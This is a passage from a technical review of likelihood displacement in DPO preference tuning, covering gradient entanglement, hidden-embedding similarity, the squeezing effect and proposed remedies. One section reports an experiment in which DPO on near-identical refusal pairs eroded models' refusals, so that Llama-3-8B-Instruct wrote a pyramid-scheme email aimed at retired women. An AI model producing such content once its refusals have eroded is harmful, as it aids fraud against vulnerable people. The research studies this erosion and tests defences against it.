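Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, the cosine between them is 0.6 and both incentives are 1. The inner product is $1 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, so the chosen log-probability changes at a rate of $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and the rejected one at $1.2 - 4 = -2.8$. Both fall, but the margin grows at a rate of 2.6. With equal incentives the margin's growth rate is $d\,|s_w - s_l|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss never rises, whichever way the two log-probabilities move.

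| Length of chosen gradient | Length of rejected gradient | Cosine | Chosen rate | Rejected rate | Margin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement". They show that under DPO, the chosen response's probability rises only if $s_w \cdot s_l \le |s_w|^2$, and the rejected response's probability falls only if $s_w \cdot s_l \le |s_l|^2$. Both happen only if the inner product is at most the smaller of the two squared lengths.

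Overlap alone is therefore not enough to pull the chosen response down. The rejected gradient must also be longer than the chosen one, and Yuan and colleagues often found that it was. Part of the reason is how a model turns scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores has a length of at most 0.14 when the token's probability is 0.9, but at least 0.9 when its probability is 0.1. As training makes the rejected response less likely, its gradient tends to lengthen, which makes it easier to pull the chosen response down.

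On TL;DR, the cosines between the two gradients were roughly 0.8 to 0.9, both for Mistral-7B, whose chosen and rejected responses rose together, and for Llama-3 8B, whose responses fell together. At a cosine of 0.85, both responses fall once the rejected gradient is 18% longer than the chosen one, and both rise once the chosen gradient is 18% longer. So modest differences in gradient length could explain why similar training runs move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues' appeal to general forgetting can't account for the joint rise. (Unequal incentives widen the options: in the worked example, a chosen incentive between 1.2 and 3.33 times the rejected one would send the two responses in opposite directions.)

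For a single pair and a very small step, these conditions follow from calculus and hold whatever makes the gradients overlap. It takes evidence to show that similar responses produce overlapping gradients, and that this overlap causes the falls researchers see in practice.

### Words that both responses share

The simplest kind of similarity is shared wording. When the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", DPO pushes the score of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". If the model predicts the word with probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. Insofar as the two contexts share parameters, the larger downward push makes "sentiment" less likely after "Positive" too.

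Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for two responses that differ in one token, using a simplified model in which training adjusts the next-token scores directly. After one DPO step, the tokens before the difference keep their probabilities, the differing token in the chosen response becomes more likely, and every token after it becomes less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more probability the chosen response loses overall. Like Pal and colleagues, they assume that the tokens in the shared ending are at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one.

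To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. They then ran DPO with the true label as chosen and the opposite label as rejected. Only the wording of the labels differed between datasets.

| Format of the chosen response | Chosen log-probability | Cosine between the full gradients |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | Rose | Fell quickly and stayed negative |
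| "Positive sentiment" | Fell | Positive |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | Fell further | Positive and higher |

Yuan and colleagues also compared gradients token by token in another format, which has words both before and after the label. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for matching words were strongly aligned, with cosines close to 1 for some. So the words that carry the preference did not cause the entanglement. This suggests applying the loss only to the tokens that distinguish the two responses. They sketch such a loss, with a learned mask that picks out the important tokens, but do not test it.

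However, in both formats with a shared ending, the chosen response became less likely even though the gradients satisfied the condition for it to become more likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their first-order approximation, which is exact only for tiny steps, may be too loose. The mismatch may also arise because the condition covers only one pair at a time. Every pair in this dataset had the same ending, so training on each pair could lower the ending's probability for all the others. Either way, the experiment supports the link between shared wording and displacement better than it supports the exact condition.

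### One prompt and one token

Shared wording can't fully explain displacement, which also occurred in the one-token tests, where the two responses had no words in common. Razin and colleagues therefore look for similarity in the model's internal representations. By its last step, a language model has condensed the prompt and the text so far into one vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, and the token's score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

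Their theorems use a simplification called the unconstrained features model, in which training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. In a real network, the embeddings come from many layers with shared weights, so changing one changes others. The simplification ignores this, but it gives an exact formula for the change in each probability.

When both responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. This changes the score of any token $z$ in proportion to

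$$W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

The step also adjusts the two unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's score by $|h|^2$ and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount.

A small example shows how the opposite of the chosen answer can become more likely. Let the unembeddings have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 2) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, then $W_w - W_l$ is (0, −1), because the negation they share cancels and leaves only the difference in emphasis. Moving $h$ in this direction changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by 0. The update to the unembeddings also adds $|h|^2$ to the score of "No" and subtracts it from that of "Never", so if $|h|^2$ is 0.5, the total changes are −0.5, −2.5 and 0. The score of "Yes" has risen relative to that of "No",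 and once "Never" is rare, any further gain in the probability of "Yes" comes mainly at the expense of "No".

Real unembeddings show the same pattern. With "No" chosen and "Never" rejected in Gemma-2B, the component of $W_w - W_l$ along the chosen token's unembedding has length 0.16, and the perpendicular component has length 3.14. The perpendicular component was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair that Razin and colleagues examined.

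If the hidden embedding $h$ can't change, only the $|h|^2$ terms remain, and the chosen token never becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues prove this for the fixed-embedding model that other researchers had used to describe the squeezing effect. Yuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a model in which only the last layer is trained. When responses are single tokens, displacement therefore requires hidden embeddings that change during training.

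The one-token tests covered three models, each with two pairs of tokens. Each run took 100 DPO steps after SFT on 1,000 prompts. Further runs skipped SFT or replaced DPO with IPO. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model and pair | DPO | DPO without SFT | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
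| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.98 to 0.85 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.86 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.46 to 0.36 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.94 to 0.10 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.99 to 0.00 | 0.91 to 0.66 |

Under IPO, the drop almost disappeared in Llama-3-8B when "Yes" was preferred over "No", but it was as bad as before in OLMo-1B when "No" was preferred over "Never". Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO than for DPO, because IPO was unstable at higher rates, so the models changed more slowly. IPO's finite target probably doesn't explain the milder results, because they set its coefficient to 0.01, which puts the target at a margin of 50, far too large to limit training on a choice between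 two tokens.

The drops during training look more alarming than the final outcomes. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" gained about 0.53 in probability within five steps before collapsing in favour of other spellings of "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for " no" in lower case with a space before it. In four of the six DPO settings that followed SFT, including "Sure" over "Yes", the chosen token was among those that had gained most by step 100, so it ended above its starting probability despite dropping along the way. These runs show that the mechanism exists and that probability can shift to an opposite answer, at least for a time, but they are weaker evidence that it stays there.

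### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, the chosen response's rate of change also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position in both responses. In the theorem, each inner product between two of these embeddings has its own coefficient, which can be anywhere from −2 to 2 and depends on the model's next-token predictions. A positive coefficient means that similarity between the chosen and rejected embeddings pushes the chosen response down. Across three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues set them all to one, which produces the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

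$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - |H_w|^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one. A higher score means the responses are more similar, and the chosen log-probability should fall more. The formula has the same form as the gradient-flow equation. With equal incentives, the chosen log-probability falls at a rate proportional to $s_w \cdot s_l - |s_w|^2$, and CHES replaces the gradients with sums of hidden embeddings. Computing CHES takes one pass of the data through the model and no training.

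To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each subset with DPO. On UltraFeedback, each higher-scoring subset caused more displacement than the one below it in every model. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

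They repeated the procedure with two other similarity measures, one based on edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into the other) and one based only on the final hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In nearly all of the subsets selected with these measures, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small. This also suggests that most pairs in UltraFeedback do little harm on their own, and that a high-scoring minority accounts for much of the displacement.

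The failure of edit distance is compatible with the findings of Pal and colleagues and the sentiment experiment, where pairs that differed by a word or two caused displacement. Edit distance can matter a great deal among such near copies and still be useless for ranking ordinary pairs. UltraFeedback's paired answers usually come from different models, and even its most similar pairs may have little wording in common.

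A more serious problem is that CHES partly measures response length. Over 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms to the score and a longer chosen response adds negative ones. One of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs has two tutorials on braiding hair, a chosen one of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. One of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs has a 508-token crab bisque recipe as the chosen answer and a 16-token rejected answer that contains no recipe.

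Length may be part of the true cause, since a longer response usually has a larger gradient, and a large gradient from the rejected response lowers the probability of the chosen one. But the tests did not include the difference in length as a separate measure, so they can't show how much the embeddings add to a token count.

### Overlap between different pairs

A chosen response can also lose probability because of pairs that belong to other prompts. Razin and colleagues derive this effect for single-token responses. Suppose one pair in a dataset prefers "Yes" to "No", and another pair, for a different prompt, prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.3 and "Maybe" 0.1 after the first prompt, the effect on "Yes" of training on the second pair has a coefficient of $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, multiplied by the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. When that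 inner product is positive, the second pair makes "Yes" less likely, although the two pairs share no tokens and do not conflict. The effect is much stronger if "Yes" is itself the rejected response to the second prompt.

This gives a reason for Tajwar and colleagues' toy result, in which the chosen response became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same kind of interference in a language model. A single training step on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also made responses similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, but barely affected unrelated text. With many pairs, updates from one pair began to affect related responses in others. The paper calls this semantic spillover and proposes it as a possible cause of displacement.

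Training on one pair can change the probabilities of responses in other pairs, which complicates the use of any score computed one pair at a time. A pair with very different responses may look harmless by such a score and still lower the probability of a chosen response elsewhere in the dataset.

### Training a model to refuse

The most serious evidence for the overlap view is Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, in which DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. They began with 450 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behaviour, and kept the 435 that had suitable human-labelled answers. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses to every request, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model ranked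 them. They trained on about 370 requests and tested on the rest.

Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. On these pairs, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over a very similar one. After one pass through the data, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate had fallen too, from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models' rates are for the training requests, and the falls on the test requests were similar. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 48.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 59.2 for Gemma-2B-IT.

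For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked to write an email to draw retired women into a healthcare pyramid scheme. Before training it refused twice in nearly the same words, but afterwards it wrote the email. The usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain the change, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety. The reward model's ranking of refusals doesn't explain it either, because breaking ties at random gave similar results.

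Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of refusals and, separately, only on pairs of compliant answers. Refusal rates fell in both cases. This makes sense for pairs of refusals, because the chosen refusal loses probability and compliant answers can gain it. It is harder to explain for pairs of compliant answers, where the chosen response that loses probability is itself compliant and one might expect refusals to gain. The overlap between the two responses predicts that the chosen one will lose probability, but for long responses it gives little idea of which others will gain it. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for these gains, but they say that its coefficients are hard to predict and leave the question for later work.

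### Three repairs compared

They then tried three ways to prevent the loss of refusals. The first kept only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The second kept all the data and added an SFT term on the chosen responses. The third replaced the model's own responses with "gold" ones, written by various other models and labelled by people, so that every pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer.

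All three prevented the fall in refusal rates. Filtering raised the rates further than the SFT term did, even though the researchers tried three strengths for that term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate. The changes in the log-probability of the chosen responses did not follow the same pattern.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |
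| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

With the filtered data, chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability, yet the models refused more often. IPO gave the same pattern. Filtering out similar pairs changed which responses gained probability but evidently didn't stop displacement, which it was meant to prevent.

The content of the remaining pairs offers a simpler explanation. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so the filter kept mostly pairs in which the rejected response was compliant. Training on those pairs makes compliance less likely. Gold pairs have the same contrast by design and worked without filtering. If this is the main reason, a developer could get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs whose two responses have different labels, which doesn't require hidden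 embeddings. Razin and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two filters.

The amount of training also differed. Five percent of the 370 pairs is about 18, which at a batch size of 32 takes one update per pass, against about 12 for the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Fewer updates could explain some of the protection, but not the rise above the original refusal rates. The gold runs had the full number of updates but one-fifth the learning rate, so they don't cleanly separate the effects either.

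### The cost of discarding similar pairs

Each pair requires two generated responses and a judgement, so discarding 95% of a dataset wastes a lot of work. At that rate, a developer who wanted 1,000 filtered pairs would need to generate 40,000 responses to 20,000 prompts. Developers could reduce the waste by sampling several responses to each prompt and using CHES to select two that differ clearly, which Razin and colleagues suggest but did not test.

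The discarded pairs may also contain the information a developer most wants. Someone refining a capable model often has to choose between two good answers, one slightly clearer or more accurate than the other. A filter that favours contrast removes these comparisons first. In the refusal experiment, losing these pairs hardly mattered, because the only aim was to refuse and it made little difference which of two refusals the model preferred. For a general assistant, the same filter could leave a dataset that teaches the model little more than to avoid obviously bad answers.

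No experiment in the paper measures this cost. Razin and colleagues tested filtering only on refusals and note that its effect on general instruction following has yet to be studied. They also point out that DPO has often improved general performance without a filter, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there and may not need fixing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, from September 2026, still cites their refusal result as evidence that filtering can work better than an SFT term. It adds that the margin is a good proxy for the real training goal only when the chosen response is distinctly better than the rejected one, which is another reason to prefer pairs with a clear contrast.

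## The view that pushing down unlikely responses lowers almost all others

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a general account of where the lost probability goes, which the overlap view leaves open. When training pushes down an output that was already unlikely, most other outputs also lose probability, and the model's most likely output gains it. They call this the squeezing effect. It should be strongest with off-policy pairs, whose rejected responses are often unlikely under the model before training.

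### Three factors in one update

Their analysis starts from a general question: if a model takes one training step on one example, how do its predictions on another example change? For a small step, the answer is a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

Here $x_u$ is the example used for the update, $x_o$ is the one being observed and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a language model, $x_u$ and $x_o$ each include the prompt and the text so far.

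The factor $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's next-token logits. In SFT, $G$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. A step against this gradient raises the correct token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. DPO has one such term for each response, with opposite signs and the shared multiplier $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

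$K$ measures how much a change in the scores for one example affects the scores for another through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland illustrate it with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but barely affects the predictions for dissimilar digits. The last factor, $A$, converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. It depends only on the current predictions and keeps the probabilities summing to one.

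For a language model, $K$ is too large to compute, so the analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption directly for the digit network, but only through an indirect bound for language models.

### A negative update through a softmax

A softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Training can therefore make an output less likely by lowering its score or by raising other scores, which enlarges the sum. Gradient descent does both. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the joint paper, Ren (2025) points out that raising the score of the most likely output enlarges the sum fastest, so that score rises most.

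If $y$ is the output being pushed down and $p_i$ is the current probability of output $i$, a unit step changes the scores by

$$\Delta s_i = p_i \;\; (i \neq y), \qquad \Delta s_y = p_y - 1$$

Suppose four outputs, A to D, have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows what happens when training pushes down either the least likely output, D, or the most likely one, A.

| Output | Before | Score change, D pushed down | After | Score change, A pushed down | After |
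|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 | −0.40 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 | +0.30 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 | +0.09 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | +0.01 | 0.011 |

Pushing down A lowers its probability and raises that of every other response, as expected. Pushing down D makes B and C less likely too, although the update did not target them. D had a probability of only 0.01 to lose, so about nine-tenths of A's gain comes from B and C.

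For a small step, the formula gives an exact condition for who gains. The log-probability of any output other than $y$ changes in proportion to

$$p_i - \Big(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y\Big)$$

An output gains only if its probability exceeds the threshold in brackets. In the example, the sum of squares is 0.458. When training pushes down D, the threshold is 0.448, and only A is above it. When training pushes down A, the threshold is negative, so every other output gains. The sum of squares is larger when a few outputs hold most of the probability, so squeezing is worse in a confident model. It is also worse when $p_y$ is small.

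Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a model with fixed internal features and a single prediction, the output that training pushes down always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. How the remaining probabilities change depends on the shape of the distribution, so they describe this as a trend.

They also simulated a model with 50 possible outputs, seven of which had fairly high probabilities. Pushing down the most likely output moved its probability to three others in that group and left the rest nearly unchanged. Pushing down an output with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the most likely one and lowered all the others, including those three. The effect was clearer with 1,000 outputs, and a language model typically chooses among more than 50,000 tokens. *SPS* (2026) applies the same analysis to reinforcement learning, where poorly rewarded answers also receive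 negative updates, and attributes a loss of variety in the model's answers to this effect.

### Where the probability went in trained models

To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion on 5,000 pairs from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses and many other kinds of text, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of each response, answers to other prompts, random English sentences and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

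During SFT, the chosen responses became steadily more likely, while the probability of their rephrasings rose at first and then declined slowly. Under off-policy DPO, every kind of tracked response lost probability much faster than the rephrasings had during SFT, although the chosen response's probability often rose briefly first. The rejected response lost probability faster than its rephrasings, and the chosen response lost it more slowly than its own rephrasings, which is consistent with the role of $K$.

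Ren and Sutherland doubt that overlap with the rejected response could cause such a fast and general decline, because $K$ weakens any influence that passes from one response to another. To find where the missing probability went, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in a chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For comparison, SFT with a similar learning rate raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

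They call this sum the log-probability of the greedy output, but each top token follows the words of the chosen response rather than the previous top tokens. The sum therefore doesn't belong to a text the model would write, and the top tokens together may not form a sentence. The rise shows that the model became more certain of the next token all along the chosen response. Since the chosen response was losing probability, many of the tokens the model became more certain of must have differed from those in the response.

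Squeezing should also be worse when DPO follows longer SFT on the chosen responses, because longer SFT concentrates the model's predictions and makes rejected responses less likely. In a comparison of zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, the tracked responses did decline faster after more epochs. This suggests that squeezing contributes to the decline, but ordinary forgetting could also explain the result, since a model that has memorised its chosen responses has more probability to lose.

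Very concentrated predictions can also make a model repeat itself, because the same few phrases remain the most likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes start repeating phrases after preference tuning. The most likely tokens reflect what the model learned before DPO, and the mechanism does not ensure that they are good.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If the problem comes from pushing down unlikely text, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before ordinary DPO. This teaches the model answers that DPO will then train it to avoid, but they expected DPO to reverse this easily, because its gradient is large as long as the model has not separated the two responses.

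They tested the idea on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs and two epochs of SFT. One model had SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, and the baseline had SFT on the chosen responses only. Both then went through identical DPO training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to about 1,000 test prompts. A win rate above 0.50 means the judge preferred the model trained on both responses more often than the baseline.

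| DPO epochs | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect, but better after it, although the judges disagreed about how much. With 1,000 comparisons the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so Claude's verdict after two epochs cannot be distinguished from a tie. The researchers removed degenerate answers before judging, and the new method produced fewer of them, so the win rates may understate its advantage.

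The log-probabilities moved as predicted. Those of all the tracked responses fell more slowly than in the baseline. The total log-probability of the most likely tokens dropped visibly when DPO began and ended well below the baseline's, because in many places those tokens now belonged to the rejected responses that training was pushing down.

A later test by Mouiche and Bahi was less favourable. They applied the same two stages to Pythia-410M, also with 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. The chosen responses lost 12.2 log units during DPO, slightly more than after ordinary SFT, and unrelated responses lost 20.3, about a quarter less. The extra training reduced the general decline but did not protect the chosen responses. The two tests used models of different sizes and families, which may explain the different results, but this one makes it hard to recommend the method for preventing displacement.

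### When the two updates cancel

The theory of squeezing describes a negative update on its own, but DPO always pairs it with a positive one. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the positive update includes a term that lowers each token's score in proportion to its probability, and the negative update includes an equal and opposite term. The two terms cancel, so the chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls by the same amount, and no other score changes.

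In the four-output example, let B be the chosen output and D the rejected one. A unit step up for B and down for D changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.398, 0.540, 0.060 and 0.002. D is as unlikely as before, but now A, initially the most likely output, loses a third of its probability and B gains. This is why squeezing cannot account for Razin and colleagues' single-token tests. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation in an appendix and leave the interaction between the two updates to later work.

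Ren examines the question in the thesis using a pair of responses that begin "I think" and "I don't believe". The two updates cancel completely at the word "I". At the next word, the softmax terms still cancel because both words follow the same text, and training favours "think" over "don't". After that, the model predicts each word of the rejected response from a context that the chosen response doesn't contain, so no positive update offsets the negative one.

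This preserves the squeezing effect as an explanation for long responses, but it weakens the case against the overlap view. The squeezing happens in contexts such as "I don't", which are not part of the chosen response. It can lower the chosen response's probability only if the changes carry over to that response's own contexts, which again depends on $K$. If $K$ makes overlap too weak to explain the general decline, it should weaken squeezing too. The two accounts depend on each other more than their proponents suggest, because the softmax determines which tokens gain in a given context and the similarity of contexts determines how far that change spreads.

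Ren responds that the small effects of negative updates could add up to a large one over long responses and many examples, because these updates keep adding probability to the same few words that were already likely. Positive updates raise the probability of different words in different places, since many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, so their effects stay local and scattered.

To support this, he trained a simple model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens on random sequences, to predict each token from the one before. With positive updates alone, the predictions became flatter. With equal numbers of positive and negative updates, they became more concentrated, so pairing did not prevent concentration. However, the random data make this result hard to interpret. If chosen and rejected tokens come from the same uniform distribution, the average update is zero and the scores drift apart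 at random, which concentrates the predictions even without squeezing.

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues shows another limit of this view. The model itself generated the response pairs, so the rejected responses were not unusually unlikely at the start, yet displacement was severe.

### Damping the push on easy negatives

A more direct remedy than changing the SFT stage is to push less on rejected responses that are already unlikely, which researchers call easy negatives. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, do this for vision-language models, which answer in text about images. Their loss multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a weight $w$:

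$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - w\,\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected response, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes. With the default floor of −3 and $\tau = 1$, a response that averages −1 per token keeps 88% of its weight, and one that averages −5 keeps 12%. Training treats $w$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

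DPO already reduces its gradient for pairs that the model ranks correctly, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it does so too slowly. When the model gives the label a probability of 80%, the gradient is still 40% as strong as at the start.

The damped loss can also strengthen the push on the chosen response. In the earlier example, the chosen response fell from −100 to −120 and the rejected one from −100 to −150. If both are 30 tokens long, the rejected response averages −5 per token, so its weight is 0.12. The weighted margin is then −20 + 6 = −14, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 1.62. The DPO loss is only 0.049, so under DPO this pair has little further effect on training. The damped loss pushes the chosen response up 17 times as hard as DPO does and the rejected one down about twice as hard, so its main effect here is to shift the balance towards raising the chosen response.

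Gate-DPO, by Mouiche and Bahi, describes the same effect and uses the same loss with a different weight. One version bases the weight on the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and cuts it to half when that mean is 0.10. Another uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to reduce the weight. The paper compares both versions with other losses on Pythia-410M.

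| Method | Change in margin | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The comparison with IPO is the most informative because both methods reached the same margin. IPO, which does not treat unlikely responses differently, produced most of the same improvement over DPO in the likelihood of chosen responses, so limiting the margin may account for much of that improvement. However, gating still kept the chosen and unrelated responses more likely than IPO did at the same margin, as expected under the squeezing account.

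Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, mainly by training the model to caption photographs. GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions by altering details of the preferred ones. On a fixed set of 1,000 images, DPO often gave more than 80% of the probability to the top token, while the damped version kept it at about 50 to 60%. The method also has a modified SFT stage before the preference stage. The researchers removed parts of the procedure one at a time, and the table shows the resulting CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human-written captions.

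| Training | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 136.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 136.9 |
| Full method | 142.6 |
| Weight fixed at a constant | 141.5 |
| No preference stage | 140.7 |
| No modified SFT stage | 137.6 |
| Extremely easy negatives left in | 137.4 |

Holding the adaptive weight constant lowered performance by 1.1 points, while dropping the modified SFT stage lowered it by 5.0, so the paper's figures do not support its claim that the weight is the main source of the gains. The last row is better evidence for the squeezing account, because the model did worse with extremely easy negatives left in than with no preference training at all. A simple filter that discards pairs with such negatives may therefore provide most of the benefit of the second stage.

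It is also unclear what the modified SFT stage does. The paper describes it as keeping rejected captions from becoming too unlikely, much as SFT on both responses would, but the formula does the opposite, penalising rejected captions that become too likely. Anyone reproducing the largest part of the improvement would first have to find out which version the researchers ran.

The damped method's advantage over DPO did not depend on GPT-4o's captions. When the rejected captions came from the model's own beam search, which keeps several likely candidates, the damped method scored 140.8 and DPO scored 135.5, almost the same gap as before.

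### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Another remedy changes the optimiser but not the loss or the data. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapt sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training towards parameters around which the loss is flat. At each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters.

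The theory uses the same fixed-feature model as Ren and Sutherland's. It follows the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. A positive update shrinks this difference, while a negative update makes it grow, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. For a small step $\epsilon$ and a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a negative update multiplies the difference by $1 + \epsilon\lambda$. With SAM, the multiplier becomes

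$$1 + \epsilon\,(\lambda - c\lambda^2)$$

where $c$ grows with $\rho$. If $c$ is 0.5, SAM slows the growth by 20% in a direction with a curvature of 0.4, but by only 5% where the curvature is 0.1. It therefore restrains the changes that squeezing makes fastest. However, the proof treats the chosen and rejected updates separately, so it says nothing about the cases in which they cancel.

Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation needed for training because it requires a second pass through the model. Luo and colleagues perturb only the output layer, which contains 4.64% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% in Mistral-7B. Their method adds about 2 to 3% to training time. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, it raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the fall in probability of rejected ones, and stopped the most likely tokens from becoming more likely.

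Scores improved on all the main tests, mostly by modest amounts.

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH, win rate against chosen responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR, win rate against chosen responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard win rate | 19.0% | 23.1% |
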